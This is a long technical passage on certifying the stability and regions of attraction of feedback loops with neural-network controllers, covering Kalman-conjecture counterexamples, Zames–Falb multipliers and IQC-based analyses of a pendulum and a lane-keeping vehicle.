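Carrasco and colleagues report that, in discrete time, this family's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for a multiplier to preserve the positivity of monotone functions, so the family cannot be made any larger. *Robust and structure exploiting optimization algorithms* (2019) notes that it includes the older Tsypkin and Jury–Lee criteria, which are discrete-time relatives of Popov's. For a network, w and p become vectors and the weights become matrices, which makes the search considerably larger.

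### Stable for every fixed gain, unstable in the loop

With a fixed gain in place of tanh, the one-neuron loop is stable for every gain from 0 up to 1 when K < 1. So is the nonlinear loop. This agreement is what Kalman's conjecture predicts, and if the conjecture were true, one would only have to compute eigenvalues. In discrete time it fails as soon as the plant has two states. Heath, Carrasco and de la Sen (2015), in *Second-order counterexamples to the discrete-time Kalman conjecture*, give examples that a pocket calculator can confirm. One of them is

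y(k+1) = 1.8 y(k) − 0.81 y(k−1) − 2.1 sat(y(k)),

where sat leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and cuts off the rest. If a fixed gain g replaces 2.1 sat, the loop is stable for every g from 0 to 3.61. The chords of 2.1 sat have slopes between 0 and 2.1, well inside that range. Yet a loop that starts with the values 1.2756 and 1.0320 continues with −1.2756 and −1.0320, returns to 1.2756, and repeats this cycle of four steps indefinitely.

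The gains along the cycle explain why. At |y| = 1.2756 the output 2.1 corresponds to a gain of 1.646, and at |y| = 1.0320 to a gain of 2.035. If either gain is held fixed, the state shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step in the long run. Applying one after the other gives a two-step matrix with eigenvalues −1 and −0.656, and the eigenvalue −1 sustains the oscillation. Eigenvalues describe the effect of applying the same matrix repeatedly. A single application can still lengthen some vectors, and if the gain changes at the right moments, the next matrix lengthens them further before they shrink.

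*Chaos without Local Spectral Instability in a Kicked Oscillator* (Citro, Petrillo and Sornette, 2026) gives an exact condition for this effect. It applies to two successive steps of the form y(k+1) = t y(k) − b y(k−1), with the same b but different values t and t′, when each step on its own has complex eigenvalues of modulus √b < 1. The two steps together have an eigenvalue outside the unit circle precisely when t·t′ < −(1 − b)². In the saturation example, b = 0.81 and t = 1.8 − g takes the values 0.154 and −0.235. Their product is −0.0361, which equals −(1 − 0.81)². The cycle must lie on this boundary because it neither grows nor decays.

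Their own system is a damped oscillator that receives a kick at regular intervals:

y(k+1) = 1.7076 sin(y(k)) − 0.9 y(k−1) + 1.885.

The system's linearisation has eigenvalues of modulus 0.949 at every point of the state space. When the system is written as a linear plant in feedback with a scalar function, it meets Kalman's condition, because the function's slopes stay below 3.42 and the loop is stable for every fixed gain up to 3.61. Citro and colleagues simulated the system from a grid of 6,561 starting points. About 45% of the runs converged to the equilibrium, about 37% ended in chaotic motion, and the rest settled into periodic cycles. A computer-assisted proof establishes that a chaotic set exists, but the evidence that it attracts nearby trajectories is numerical.

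They also took 200,000 linearisation matrices from a chaotic trajectory and multiplied them in different orders. In the original order, small perturbations grew at a rate of 0.103 per step. Random shuffling raised the rate to 0.186, and sorting the matrices by their value of t lowered it to −0.053, which is the decay rate of each matrix by itself. The matrices were the same in all three cases, so testing them one at a time could not distinguish growth from decay.

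The counterexamples also show how much a small asymmetry can matter. Heath and colleagues consider plants with poles at 0 and a, a family that includes 1/(z(z − 0.9)). When |a| is at most 1, Kalman's conjecture holds throughout this family for odd functions but not for functions in general. For the plant (2z + 0.92)/(z(z − 0.5)), every fixed gain up to 25/23 is stable, and so is the loop with a saturation that cuts off at −1 and 1. If the lower cut-off moves to −2, the loop has a stable cycle of three steps. In a network, biases or a non-zero set point move the equilibrium, and even tanh is no longer odd when measured from the new equilibrium. The multiplier 1 − 0.45/z does not require the function to be odd, so the result for the one-neuron loop still holds after such a shift.

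A failed certificate can help locate a real instability. The heavy-ball method minimises a function by taking steps along its gradient with some momentum from the previous step. It is a feedback loop whose nonlinear part is the gradient. With standard tuning, it converges for every quadratic function, where the gradient acts as a fixed gain. Lessard and colleagues could not certify convergence for functions whose largest gradient slope is more than about 18 times the smallest. They used that failure to build a function of one variable, with a ratio of 25, on which the method never finds the minimum.

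Carrasco and colleagues conjecture that if no suitable Zames–Falb multiplier exists for some slope below the linear limit, then some function with slopes in that range destabilises the loop. If they are right, the multiplier test is not conservative. One way to test the conjecture is to compute an upper limit on the slopes that any such multiplier could certify, as *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2020) does for a set of plants on which Kalman's conjecture fails. A more direct way is to construct the destabilising function, as *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (2020) does for z/(z² − 1.8z + 0.81), the plant in the saturation example. Multipliers certify that loop for slopes up to 1.3028317, and a monotone function with slopes up to 1.3028373 makes it oscillate. The limit for fixed gains, 3.61, is almost three times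 as high.

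## An inverted pendulum and a steered vehicle: certified regions of attraction

In the one-neuron loop with delay, the state decays by itself when the neuron's output is zero. A pendulum balanced upright falls unless the controller acts. The smallest loop of this kind is

x(k+1) = 1.1 x(k) − 0.5 tanh(x(k)).

This example and its calculations do not come from a published paper, but readers can check every calculation by hand. Without the neuron, the state grows by 10% per step. With the neuron, |x| shrinks as long as 0.5 tanh|x| exceeds 0.1|x|, which holds for |x| below 4.9995, the positive solution of x = 5 tanh(x). The region of attraction is therefore the same as for the earlier loop x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − tanh(x(k)), whose steps are exactly twice as large.

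As in that loop, no proof based on the global sector [0, 1] can succeed, because the sector contains the zero function. Adding the slope bound and the off-by-one IQC does not help, because the zero function satisfies them too.

A local sector excludes the zero function. On the interval from −c to c, the ratio tanh(x)/x is smallest at the two ends, so tanh lies in the sector [α, 1] with α = tanh(c)/c. Take V = x² and give the sector inequality the weight 1.25. Then

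V(x⁺) − V(x) + 1.25 (w − αx)(x − w) = −w² + (0.15 + 1.25α)xw − (1.25α − 0.21)x².

The right side is negative for all non-zero (x, w) if (0.15 + 1.25α)² < 4(1.25α − 0.21). This condition rearranges to 1.5625(α − 0.2)(α − 2.76) < 0, which holds for 0.2 < α ≤ 1. Since tanh(c)/c exceeds 0.2 exactly when c is below 4.9995, the proof works for every such c. The proof also shows that |x| falls at each step, so a state that starts in the interval never leaves it and the local sector stays valid. The certified region therefore extends to the true boundary.

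This exactness depends on having one state and one neuron. The interval on which the sector holds is also a level set of V, and the neuron's smallest ratio occurs at the edge of that interval. In a network with 64 neurons and a plant with four states, the set on which the sectors hold has a different shape from the level sets of V, and the neurons do not all reach their smallest ratios at the same state.

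### Local bounds for a whole network

Yin, Seiler and Arcak extend the scalar argument to networks. They start with a bound on the first layer's inputs and use it to derive a local sector for every neuron.

If the network has biases, the neurons have non-zero inputs at equilibrium, and each neuron's sector must be centred on its own equilibrium point (vₑ, φ(vₑ)). The two lines that bound this offset sector pass through that point instead of the origin. Suppose a tanh neuron has equilibrium input 1 and its input stays between 0 and 2. The chord from the equilibrium point to the point at v = 0 has slope 0.76, the chord to the point at v = 2 has slope 0.20, and the chords to points in between have intermediate slopes. Measured from equilibrium, the neuron therefore lies in the sector [0.20, 0.76]. A neuron with equilibrium input 0 and an interval of the same length, from −1 to 1, lies in [0.76,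 1]. The offset sector has lower slopes because neurons near saturation respond less to a change in the state.

The intervals for the deeper layers come from interval bound propagation. Suppose that the outputs of one layer lie in intervals with midpoints cⱼ and half-widths rⱼ. A neuron in the next layer with weights yⱼ then has an input between

Σ yⱼcⱼ − Σ |yⱼ|rⱼ and Σ yⱼcⱼ + Σ |yⱼ|rⱼ,

plus its bias, if it has one. Because tanh is increasing, applying it to the two ends of this interval gives the interval for the neuron's output. Repeating the two operations layer by layer takes almost no computing time.

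However, the intervals are often too wide, because the sum with absolute values treats the outputs of a layer as if each could take its worst value independently of the others. In fact all of them depend on the same state. A deliberately redundant network shows what this costs. Let two first-layer neurons both receive x, and let a third neuron receive 2w₁ − w₂:

x(k+1) = 1.1 x(k) − 0.5 w₃(k), w₁ = w₂ = tanh(x), w₃ = tanh(2w₁ − w₂).

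Since w₁ and w₂ are equal, the third neuron's input is tanh(x), and the loop converges from every initial state with |x| below 3.81. Interval propagation bounds that input between −3 tanh(c) and 3 tanh(c), which is three times the true range. The sectors for w₁ and w₂ also allow the two outputs to differ, for example w₁ = αx and w₂ = x. The table gives the largest c for which the sectors exclude every set of fixed gains that would stop the state from shrinking, so no proof based on those sectors can certify a larger c.

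| Interval for the third neuron's input | w₁ and w₂ treated separately | w₁ = w₂ known |
|---|---|---|
| Propagated, ±3 tanh(c) | 1.06 | 1.65 |
| Exact, ±tanh(c) | 1.42 | 3.81 |

The standard method, the top left entry, covers less than a third of the true interval. Correcting only one of the two errors helps little. The second column needs a constraint that compares two neurons at the same instant. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, apply the slope bound to pairs of neurons in this way. When the two inputs are equal, the resulting inequality reduces to −(w₁ − w₂)² ≥ 0, which forces the outputs to be equal too. They also point out that the number of pairs grows quickly. A network with 64 neurons has 2,016 pairs.

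### The stability theorem

Measure x, v and w from their equilibrium values. Let v̄ᵢ be the largest deviation allowed for the input of first-layer neuron i, and let Wᵢ be the row of first-layer weights that produces this input. Interval propagation supplies a sector [αᵢ, βᵢ] for every neuron. The first theorem of Yin, Seiler and Arcak asks for a positive definite matrix P and weights λᵢ ≥ 0 that satisfy two conditions. With V(x) = xᵀPx, the decrease condition is

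V(x⁺) − V(x) + 2 Σ λᵢ (wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for all x and w that are not both zero, where the sum runs over all neurons and v follows from x and w through the weights of the network. The containment condition is that the matrix

[ v̄ᵢ²  Wᵢ ; Wᵢᵀ  P ]

be positive semidefinite for every first-layer neuron. Both conditions are LMIs in P and λ. If they hold, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable and the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 belongs to its region of attraction.

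The inputs of the first layer are linear in x, so each limit |Wᵢx| ≤ v̄ᵢ describes a slab between two parallel planes in the state space. The largest value of |Wᵢx| on the ellipsoid is the square root of WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ. The matrix above is positive semidefinite exactly when this value is at most v̄ᵢ, so the containment condition places the ellipsoid inside every slab. In the scalar example, W is 1 and v̄ is c, so the condition becomes P ≥ 1/c², and the smallest such P gives the interval from −c to c.

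The decrease of V relies on the local sectors, which hold only while the state stays in the slabs, and the state stays there only because V decreases. This reasoning is not circular, because the decrease at each step keeps the state in the slabs at the next step. Suppose x(k) lies in the ellipsoid. By containment, the first-layer inputs at step k stay within their limits. Interval propagation shows that the same is true of every other neuron's input at step k, so all the sector inequalities hold at that step. The decrease condition then gives V(x(k+1)) ≤ V(x(k)) ≤ 1, so x(k+1) lies in the ellipsoid. The initial state lies in the ellipsoid by assumption, so by induction every later state does too. Since V falls by at least a fixed multiple of |x|² at each step, the state converges to the equilibrium.

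The order matters because a discrete-time state can jump outside the slabs in a single step, so checking that V decreases wherever the sectors hold would not be enough. The same problem arises when V is a neural network and its level sets have no simple shape. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) handles it with two regions. A verifier confirms that V decreases on the first, X, and the second is a larger region that contains every state the loop can reach from X in one step. The paper sets c below the smallest value of V on the part of the larger region outside X. A state in X with V < c then cannot jump out of X, because V would have to increase. With an ellipsoid and slabs, the containment condition prevents such jumps, so no second region is needed.

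### Choosing the first-layer limit

The limits v̄ᵢ must be fixed before the optimisation because the sectors depend on them nonlinearly. A small limit gives narrow sectors, which make the decrease condition easier to satisfy, but it also narrows the slabs and leaves little room for the ellipsoid. A large limit leaves more room but loosens the sectors. Past some value, the sectors admit a component that destabilises the loop, so the SDP has no solution.

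Yin, Seiler and Arcak suggest using the same limit δ for every first-layer neuron, solving the SDP for a grid of values and keeping the largest ellipsoid. In the scalar example, the region grows with δ until the SDP becomes infeasible just below δ = 5. With more states, the best value can lie well inside the feasible range, because looser sectors may make the ellipsoid thinner in some directions before the SDP becomes infeasible.

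"Largest" also needs a definition. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of det(P⁻¹), but maximising that determinant over P is not a convex problem, whereas minimising the trace of P is. The trace is the sum of the inverse squares of the semi-axes, so minimising it favours ellipsoids whose shortest axes are not too short. The optimal ellipsoid then depends on the units of the states, so expressing an angle in degrees instead of radians changes the result.

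### Adding an uncertainty block

The second theorem allows the plant to contain an uncertainty block Δ with input p and output q. The decrease condition gains the term rᵀMr from a hard IQC for Δ, and V again depends on both the plant state and the filter state ψ. Because the filter starts at zero, the certified region for the plant is the slice at ψ = 0 of the ellipsoid in the combined state space. This slice is the ellipsoid xᵀPₓx ≤ 1, where Pₓ is the block of P for the plant state.

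The invariance argument changes only in that it sums the decrease condition from the start, because a filter allows V to rise at a single step. Suppose the extended state has stayed in the ellipsoid up to step k. Then all the sector inequalities hold up to that step, so the sum of rᵀMr is non-negative and V at step k+1 is at most its initial value. That value is at most 1, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid. With a soft IQC, the state could leave the slabs at some intermediate time, after which the sectors no longer apply.

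The certified region is robust, meaning that every trajectory starting in it converges to the equilibrium for every Δ that satisfies the IQC. This assumes that any internal state of Δ, such as the motion of an unmodelled actuator, starts at zero.

### The inverted pendulum

The first experiment of Yin, Seiler and Arcak uses a pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a friction coefficient of 0.5 Nms/rad. Its angle θ from the upright position obeys

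ml² θ̈ = mgl sin θ − μθ̇ + sat(u),

where sat cuts off the motor torque u at 0.7 Nm in either direction. The largest torque that gravity can exert, mgl, is about 0.74 Nm. The motor can therefore hold the pendulum still at angles up to about 72°, but not at 90°, so no controller can make the equilibrium attractive from everywhere.

The controller has two layers of 32 tanh neurons. Yin and his co-authors trained it by policy gradient on a discrete-time model of the pendulum with a time step of 0.02 s. During training, they drew the torque at each step from a normal distribution centered on the network's output, so that the learning algorithm could compare the results of different torques. After training, they used the output itself as the torque. They fixed all biases at zero, which guarantees zero torque at the upright position.

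Three kinds of nonlinearity remain in this loop: the neurons, the saturation and the sine. The sine equals θ − q, where q = θ − sin θ, and the map from θ to q is treated as the uncertainty block. For angles up to 0.73 rad, or 42°, q lies in the sector [0, 0.087] and its slope lies between 0 and 0.2548. Both upper bounds can be checked at 0.73 rad, where q/θ is 0.0865 and the slope, 1 − cos θ, is 0.2548. This local sector and an off-by-one IQC built from the slope bound describe the block. The saturation also has a local sector, which is [0.7/ū, 1] if the first-layer limits imply that the network never commands more than ū.

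The analysis uses only local sectors for the neurons, with the first-layer limit δ = 0.1. Since tanh(0.1)/0.1 is 0.997, the sector for the first layer is [0.997, 1]. The 32 neurons in this layer, half of the network, are therefore linear to within 0.3% throughout the certified region. The second layer may contribute more curvature, because its inputs depend on the size of the weights.

The result is an ellipse in the plane of angle and angular velocity. It has to fit between the lines θ = ±0.73 and inside the slabs of the first layer, and Yin, Seiler and Arcak use it to confirm both assumptions afterward. They plot the ellipse with simulated trajectories, so readers can compare it by eye with the trajectories outside, but the paper doesn't give the percentage of the true region that it covers. The theorem applies to a discrete-time model of the pendulum with 0.02 s steps, so the certificate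 carries over to the continuous motion only as far as that model is accurate.

### The steered vehicle

The vehicle experiment tests the method on a larger state space. A car travels at 28 m/s (about 100 km/h), and the controller steers the front wheels to keep it in its lane. The four states are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error relative to the road, and the rates of change of both. The network again has two layers of 32 tanh neurons. Yin, Seiler and Arcak trained it by policy gradient, sampling a new road curvature at every step, up to the curvature of a bend with a 200 m radius.

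The steering angle saturates at 30° in either direction. The model adds an unknown signal q to the saturated command to account for unmodelled actuator dynamics. This signal is the output of an unknown stable linear system that has gain at most 0.1 and takes the saturated command as input. The energy of q over every horizon is therefore at most one hundredth of the energy of the saturated command, and this bound is a hard IQC with a static multiplier.

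The researchers solved the problem twice with the first-layer limit δ = 0.6, first describing the neurons by local sectors only, then adding the off-by-one IQC with local slope bounds. They also found the largest δ for which each version has a solution.

| | Local sectors | Local sectors and off-by-one IQC |
|---|---|---|
| trace(Pₓ) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| det(Pₓ⁻¹) | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest workable δ | 0.67 | 1.4 |

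The paper describes the determinant as proportional to the volume, which is loose wording, since the volume grows with its square root. The determinant rises by a factor of 3.4, and the certified volume by a factor of about 1.85. Spread over four dimensions, this is a gain of 17% in the average length of an axis. The traces give a guarantee for the least favourable direction. No semi-axis can be shorter than one divided by the square root of the trace, so every start within a distance of about 0.58 of the equilibrium is certified with the off-by-one IQC, compared with 0.47 without it. (The distance combines metres, radians and their rates, so it has no physical unit.)

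The last row of the table shows the effect of the off-by-one IQC more clearly. With local sectors alone, the proof works up to δ = 0.67, where the first-layer sector is [0.87, 1] and the neurons may deviate from a straight line by about 13%. The off-by-one IQC excludes many of the time-varying components in wider sectors, so the proof works up to δ = 1.4, where the sector is [0.63, 1] and the deviation may reach 37%. Both ellipsoids in the comparison are for δ = 0.6, which is close to the first limit but less than half the second. The factor of 1.85 therefore compares the constraints at equal δ and may understate the difference between the best regions each method could certify.

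The drawback is a larger optimisation problem. The filter for the off-by-one IQC stores one number per neuron, so V depends on 64 more variables. This raises the number of states from four to 68, and the number of independent entries in a symmetric matrix of that size from 10 to 2,346.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak plotted two slices of the vehicle's certified ellipsoid, each with the other two states at equilibrium. They did not compute the true region of attraction, which would require a search through a four-dimensional space for the worst allowed actuator. An 85% increase in the certified volume could therefore be a rise from 40% of the true region to 74%, or from 1% to less than 2%.

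An ellipsoid can miss much of the true region of attraction because of its shape alone. If the true region were a four-dimensional box, the best ellipsoid inside it would fill only 31% of its volume, even if the analysis described every neuron exactly. In two dimensions it would fill 79%, so plots of planar examples make ellipsoids seem to fit better than they do in higher dimensions.

Two features of the model limit how far the result applies to a real car. The analysis assumes a straight road, although the network was trained for bends. A bend of constant curvature moves the equilibrium, so one has to repeat the analysis with sectors centred on the new point. The model also assumes that tyre force is proportional to slip angle. With the published parameters, a steering angle of 30° on a car driving straight ahead produces a sideways acceleration of almost 39 m/s², about four times that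 of gravity. Road tyres cannot produce this, so the certificate is informative about a real car only for initial states that require much smaller steering angles.

### Larger regions in later work

These 2020 experiments are early results for networks of this kind. Pauli and colleagues later re-analysed the vehicle with richer multipliers. Other researchers changed the shape of the region, used special properties of the plant, or trained the controller so that a large region exists.

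A polynomial V of higher degree can have level sets that are not ellipsoids. Newton and Papachristodoulou search for one with sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by solving an SDP to write it as a sum of squares of other polynomials. They used the same pendulum with a torque limit of 1 Nm and a network that Pauli and colleagues had trained, with five layers of five tanh neurons. Within a box of ±0.3 rad and ±1.4 rad/s, they found a V of degree four that certified a clearly larger region than Pauli and colleagues had certified with Zames–Falb multipliers, although the multiplier analysis was easier because it used a linearised pendulum. The method of Yin, Seiler and Arcak found no solution for this network. The network and the torque limit differ from those of the original experiment, so the comparison does not show how much of the original region the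 older method had missed.

Newton and Papachristodoulou computed the true region by exhaustive search for one of their examples, a polynomial plant with three states that is unstable without control and is stabilised by another network of five layers with five neurons each. The region they certified with an ordinary quadratic V approximated the true region well. An ellipsoid therefore sometimes misses little, and the loss has to be judged case by case. Their third example, an oscillator with a cubic spring, shows the effect of the plant model. They proved global stability when they treated the cubic term exactly, but could verify only a circle of radius 0.2 when they replaced the term with a sector bound, as Yin, Seiler and Arcak do for the sine.

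Special structure in the plant can make the difficult part of the proof unnecessary. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, consider positive systems, whose states, such as concentrations or population sizes, stay non-negative if they start non-negative. Aizerman's conjecture is true for these systems, so it is enough to check the two ends of a sector for the whole network. To apply this result locally, they propagate sector bounds from the network's input to its output, then compute how far from the equilibrium a trajectory can start without leaving the range where the bounds hold.

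The example is an unstable plant with two states and a network trained to imitate a conventional controller. The network stays within the required sector while the measured output, the sum of the two states, is at most 12.2. Trajectories can rise before they fall, so the certified region is limited to the non-negative states whose sum is at most 5.12. The calculation took half a millisecond, compared with 1.03 s for the method of Yin, Seiler and Arcak, which gave a smaller region. A second variant uses a quadratic V and produced the largest region of the three in 5.45 s, but it checks that V decreases only at sampled points on a series of growing ellipses. Without a bound on how quickly the derivative of V can change between samples, this larger region is only an estimate.

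One can also train the network's weights to enlarge the region. The decrease condition is then no longer convex, because P and λ multiply the weights, which are now unknown. In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) rescale each neuron so that its sector becomes [−1, 1]. They take as unknowns P⁻¹, the inverses of the λᵢ, and the products of these with the transformed weights. In these variables the condition is an LMI, and maximising the logarithm of det(P⁻¹) is a convex problem, so volume can replace the trace as the objective. Training alternates between fitting the network to an expert's actions and solving the SDP, with a penalty on the difference between the two sets of weights.

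They tested this on the same vehicle model, without the uncertain actuator and with two layers of ten neurons. The expert was a model predictive controller, which chooses each steering angle by optimising the car's path over the next five steps. Giving the region five times as much weight raised det(P⁻¹) from 543 to 663, which increased the volume by about 10%, but the network followed the expert less closely. These determinants are much smaller than those in the earlier experiment because the ellipsoid also had to fit into a box of allowed states. The box limits the determinant to 2,500, so the two ellipsoids have about 47% and 51% of the largest possible volume. In another example, which used a model aircraft, the regions certified for the networks were larger than the one for the linear controller they had learned to imitate.

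The penalty leaves a small mismatch between the network and the certified weights. In the vehicle runs, the size of this mismatch was 0.14 and 0.08 when training stopped. A proof for the network itself therefore requires fixing the final weights and solving the convex problem of the original theorem. The pendulum example in the same paper linearises the plant and allows angles up to 2.5 rad (143°). At that angle the linear model overstates the torque of gravity by a factor of four, so the large ellipse describes the linear model rather than a pendulum.

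In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in the decrease condition to measure how far a network is from having a certificate. The eigenvalue can be differentiated with respect to the weights, so it can guide the training directly. To train the network to imitate its expert, they apply the network's steering angle as the first step of the expert's plan and optimise the remaining steps again. They then penalise the resulting rise in the cost of the whole plan, rather than the difference between the network's angle and the expert's. They demonstrate the resulting controller on a physical vehicle platform.

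The largest published regions come from methods that train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together, then verify that V decreases by dividing the state space into many small boxes. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) reports certified areas for a pendulum within a search box of ±12 in both states, which has an area of 576. With a torque limit of 1.02 mgl, the certified area rose from 187.2 for an earlier method to 457.9, or 79% of the search box. With a limit of 8.15 mgl, it reached 505.4. Both of these motors can hold the pendulum at any angle, while Yin, Seiler and Arcak allowed theirs only 0.95 mgl, too little to hold it horizontal. The new method also produces a different controller, so part of the gain may come from a larger true region rather than a better proof.

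Even these regions can be conservative. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) simulates a pendulum with a high torque limit and shows that many trajectories starting outside the verified region still converge. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) reports the same for trajectories starting outside the entire box that its verifier searched.

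## The steered vehicle again: tighter constraints and their cost

Yin and colleagues certified the steering controller with local sectors and the off-by-one IQC. In 2021, Pauli and colleagues analysed the same controller with more constraints but kept the car model, the saturation, the uncertain actuator and the containment condition. Any change in the certified region therefore comes from how they described the 64 tanh neurons and from their more careful search over the first-layer limit δ.

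### From one weight per neuron to full matrices

The diagonal circle criterion is the weighted sum of sector inequalities used so far, with one weight λᵢ for each neuron. One can also read a sector bound as a statement about gains: wᵢ = gᵢvᵢ, where gᵢ lies between αᵢ and βᵢ. For n neurons the possible gains fill an n-dimensional box. The full-block circle criterion accepts every symmetric matrix Π for which

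[v; Dv]ᵀ Π [v; Dv] ≥ 0 for all v and all D = diag(g₁, …, gₙ) in the box.

Such a form may contain products of signals from different neurons, such as w₁w₂, which the diagonal criterion never contains. The inequality must hold at every point of the box, which is hard to check. If the form is concave in each gain separately, its smallest value lies at a corner, so it is enough to check the corners. But the box has 2ⁿ corners, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64. Pauli and colleagues define this family but do not use it in their numerical examples, and they leave more scalable relaxations to future work. *An Exact, Finite Dimensional Representation for Full-Block, Circle Criterion Multipliers* (Biertümpfel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave the first finite-dimensional description of the complete set.

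The combined circle and Yakubovich criterion adds the slope bound between successive steps. It treats the change w(k) − w(k−1) as the change in v times another gain between μ and ν, which doubles the number of gains. This restricts how a neuron's output can change, but only from one step to the next. Suppose that a neuron's input goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, while its output goes from 0.5 to 1.5 and then to 0.6. Both changes have slopes between 0 and 1, but no function gives two different outputs for the input 1.

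Zames–Falb multipliers use the fact that the function stays the same. For slopes between 0 and 1, let p = v − w as in the one-neuron loop, where p and w are now vectors with one entry per neuron. With a memory of one step the constraint is

Σ [ p(k)ᵀM₀w(k) + p(k−1)ᵀM₁w(k) + p(k)ᵀM₋₁w(k−1) ] ≥ 0.

The causal family sets M₋₁ to zero, and its diagonal version is the off-by-one IQC. The acausal family keeps all three matrices and is called acausal because the last term pairs each output w with the value of p one step later. A longer filter stores ℓ earlier steps and has 2ℓ + 1 matrices, but Pauli and colleagues use ℓ = 1 in all their experiments.

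If the matrices are diagonal, the constraint relates each neuron only to its own past. Off-diagonal entries relate different neurons, either within each layer or across the whole network, and are valid only if those neurons apply the same function. The table gives the number of unknowns in each family for the ten-neuron pendulum controller discussed below and for the steering controller. The Zames–Falb rows are for the acausal family with ℓ = 1.

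| Multiplier family | Unknowns | n = 10 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal circle | n | 10 | 64 |
| Full-block circle | n(2n + 1) | 210 | 8,256 |
| Circle and Yakubovich | 2n(4n + 1) | 820 | 32,896 |
| Zames–Falb, diagonal | 3n | 30 | 192 |
| Zames–Falb, within layers | 3 × sum of squared layer sizes | 150 | 6,144 |
| Zames–Falb, all neurons | 3n² | 300 | 12,288 |

An analyst can combine families of constraints by stacking their filters and adding their inequalities. Sector constraints are still useful alongside Zames–Falb multipliers because a local sector is narrower than the local slope range. For inputs between −1.47 and 1.47, tanh lies in the sector [0.61, 1], but its slope falls to 0.19 at the ends of the interval.

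### A hard constraint from an acausal multiplier

The matrices M₀, M₁ and M₋₁ have to satisfy a condition that rests on doubly hyperdominant matrices. These are square matrices whose off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and whose rows and columns all have non-negative sums. If M is such a matrix, then pᵀMw ≥ 0 whenever the entries of p and w come from increasing functions of the same inputs that vanish at zero. For a symmetric M one can see this by rearranging the terms. Let −aᵢⱼ be the off-diagonal entries and sᵢ the row sums. Then

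pᵀMw = Σ sᵢ pᵢwᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ (pᵢ − pⱼ)(wᵢ − wⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs i < j. Every product on the right is non-negative, because p and w have the same sign and rise together. For a matrix that is not symmetric, the rearrangement inequality gives the same result.

To apply this to signals in time, list the values of p and w from time 0 to time T and write the constraint as one large matrix. For a single neuron with M₀ = 1, M₁ = −a and M₋₁ = −b, and with T = 3, the matrix is

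| | w(0) | w(1) | w(2) | w(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p(0)** | 1 | −a | 0 | 0 |
| **p(1)** | −b | 1 | −a | 0 |
| **p(2)** | 0 | −b | 1 | −a |
| **p(3)** | 0 | 0 | −b | 1 |

The matrix is doubly hyperdominant if a and b are non-negative and a + b ≤ 1. Changing T only adds or removes rows and columns at the end. Removing them takes zero or negative entries out of the remaining row and column sums, which cannot lower those sums, so the matrix is doubly hyperdominant for every T. The constraint therefore holds over every finite horizon. The same method applies to networks, with the matrices M₀, M₁ and M₋₁ in place of the numbers.

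The remaining step is to split the total into one term per time step, using only values that the filter has already received. Pauli and colleagues assign each entry of the matrix to the later of its two times, so the term for time k contains p(k)w(k), p(k−1)w(k) and p(k)w(k−1).

This rule makes the constraint hard, meaning that it holds at every step. Sum C in the first section's table of running sums follows the rule, with v in place of p, and never becomes negative, whereas Sum B, which counts the product w(k)v(k) one step later, does. Seiler and colleagues had linked constraints that hold only over infinite time to multipliers that use future values. With this rule, such a multiplier gives a hard constraint, which the local bounds for the steered vehicle require.

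### What the steering controller gained

Pauli and colleagues used bisection to find the largest δ for which the SDP has a solution, then searched smaller values for the δ that minimizes the trace of Pₓ. They report the following results, computed on an ordinary laptop.

| Constraints on the neurons | Smallest trace | Largest δ | Unknowns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal circle criterion | 3.842 | 0.67 | 98 | 0.88 s |
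| With causal Zames–Falb | 2.726 | 1.47 | 2,754 | 124 s |
| With acausal Zames–Falb | 2.696 | 1.51 | 9,442 | 2,095 s |

Adding the causal multipliers reduces the trace by 29% and takes 141 times as long. Adding acausal multipliers reduces it by a further 1.1% and takes 17 times as long as with causal multipliers alone. For each additional second, the acausal step reduces the trace by about 1/600 as much as the causal step does.

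The guaranteed distances from the equilibrium, 1/√trace, are 0.510, 0.606 and 0.609. If the ellipsoid kept its shape, the causal multipliers would double its volume and the acausal ones would increase it by another 2%. Pauli and colleagues do not report the volumes, so the true factors may differ.

These times are for solving one SDP at a fixed δ. The golden-section search over δ narrows its interval to about 1% of the original length in ten solves. Ten solves take nine seconds with the circle criterion, 21 minutes with causal multipliers and almost six hours with acausal ones.

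Searching over δ reduced the trace more than the acausal multipliers did. At δ = 0.6, Yin and colleagues had obtained traces of 4.4 with sectors alone and 2.9 with the off-by-one IQC. Both papers use the same constraints in these two cases, so the reductions to 3.842 (13%) and 2.726 (6%) come mainly from a better δ. The off-by-one IQC lowered the trace by 34% at δ = 0.6, but by 29% when each set of constraints uses its own best δ.

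In the two larger totals, most of the unknowns belong to the Lyapunov function V rather than the multipliers. Pauli and colleagues do not print a breakdown, but their three totals fit exactly if V has 7, 71 and 135 variables. Its matrices then have 28, 2,556 and 9,180 independent entries, which leaves 70, 198 and 262 unknowns for the constraints. The acausal filter has to store the previous values of both p and w, twice as many numbers as the causal one. Because V depends on every stored number, a longer filter would add many unknowns even if its multipliers were diagonal.

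The shape of the region, the interval propagation through the layers, and the treatment of each neuron as a separate function are the same in all three rows. Acausal multipliers add a comparison with the next step, and their small gain shows that, for this loop, little of the remaining loss comes from leaving that comparison out.

### Neurons that share a function

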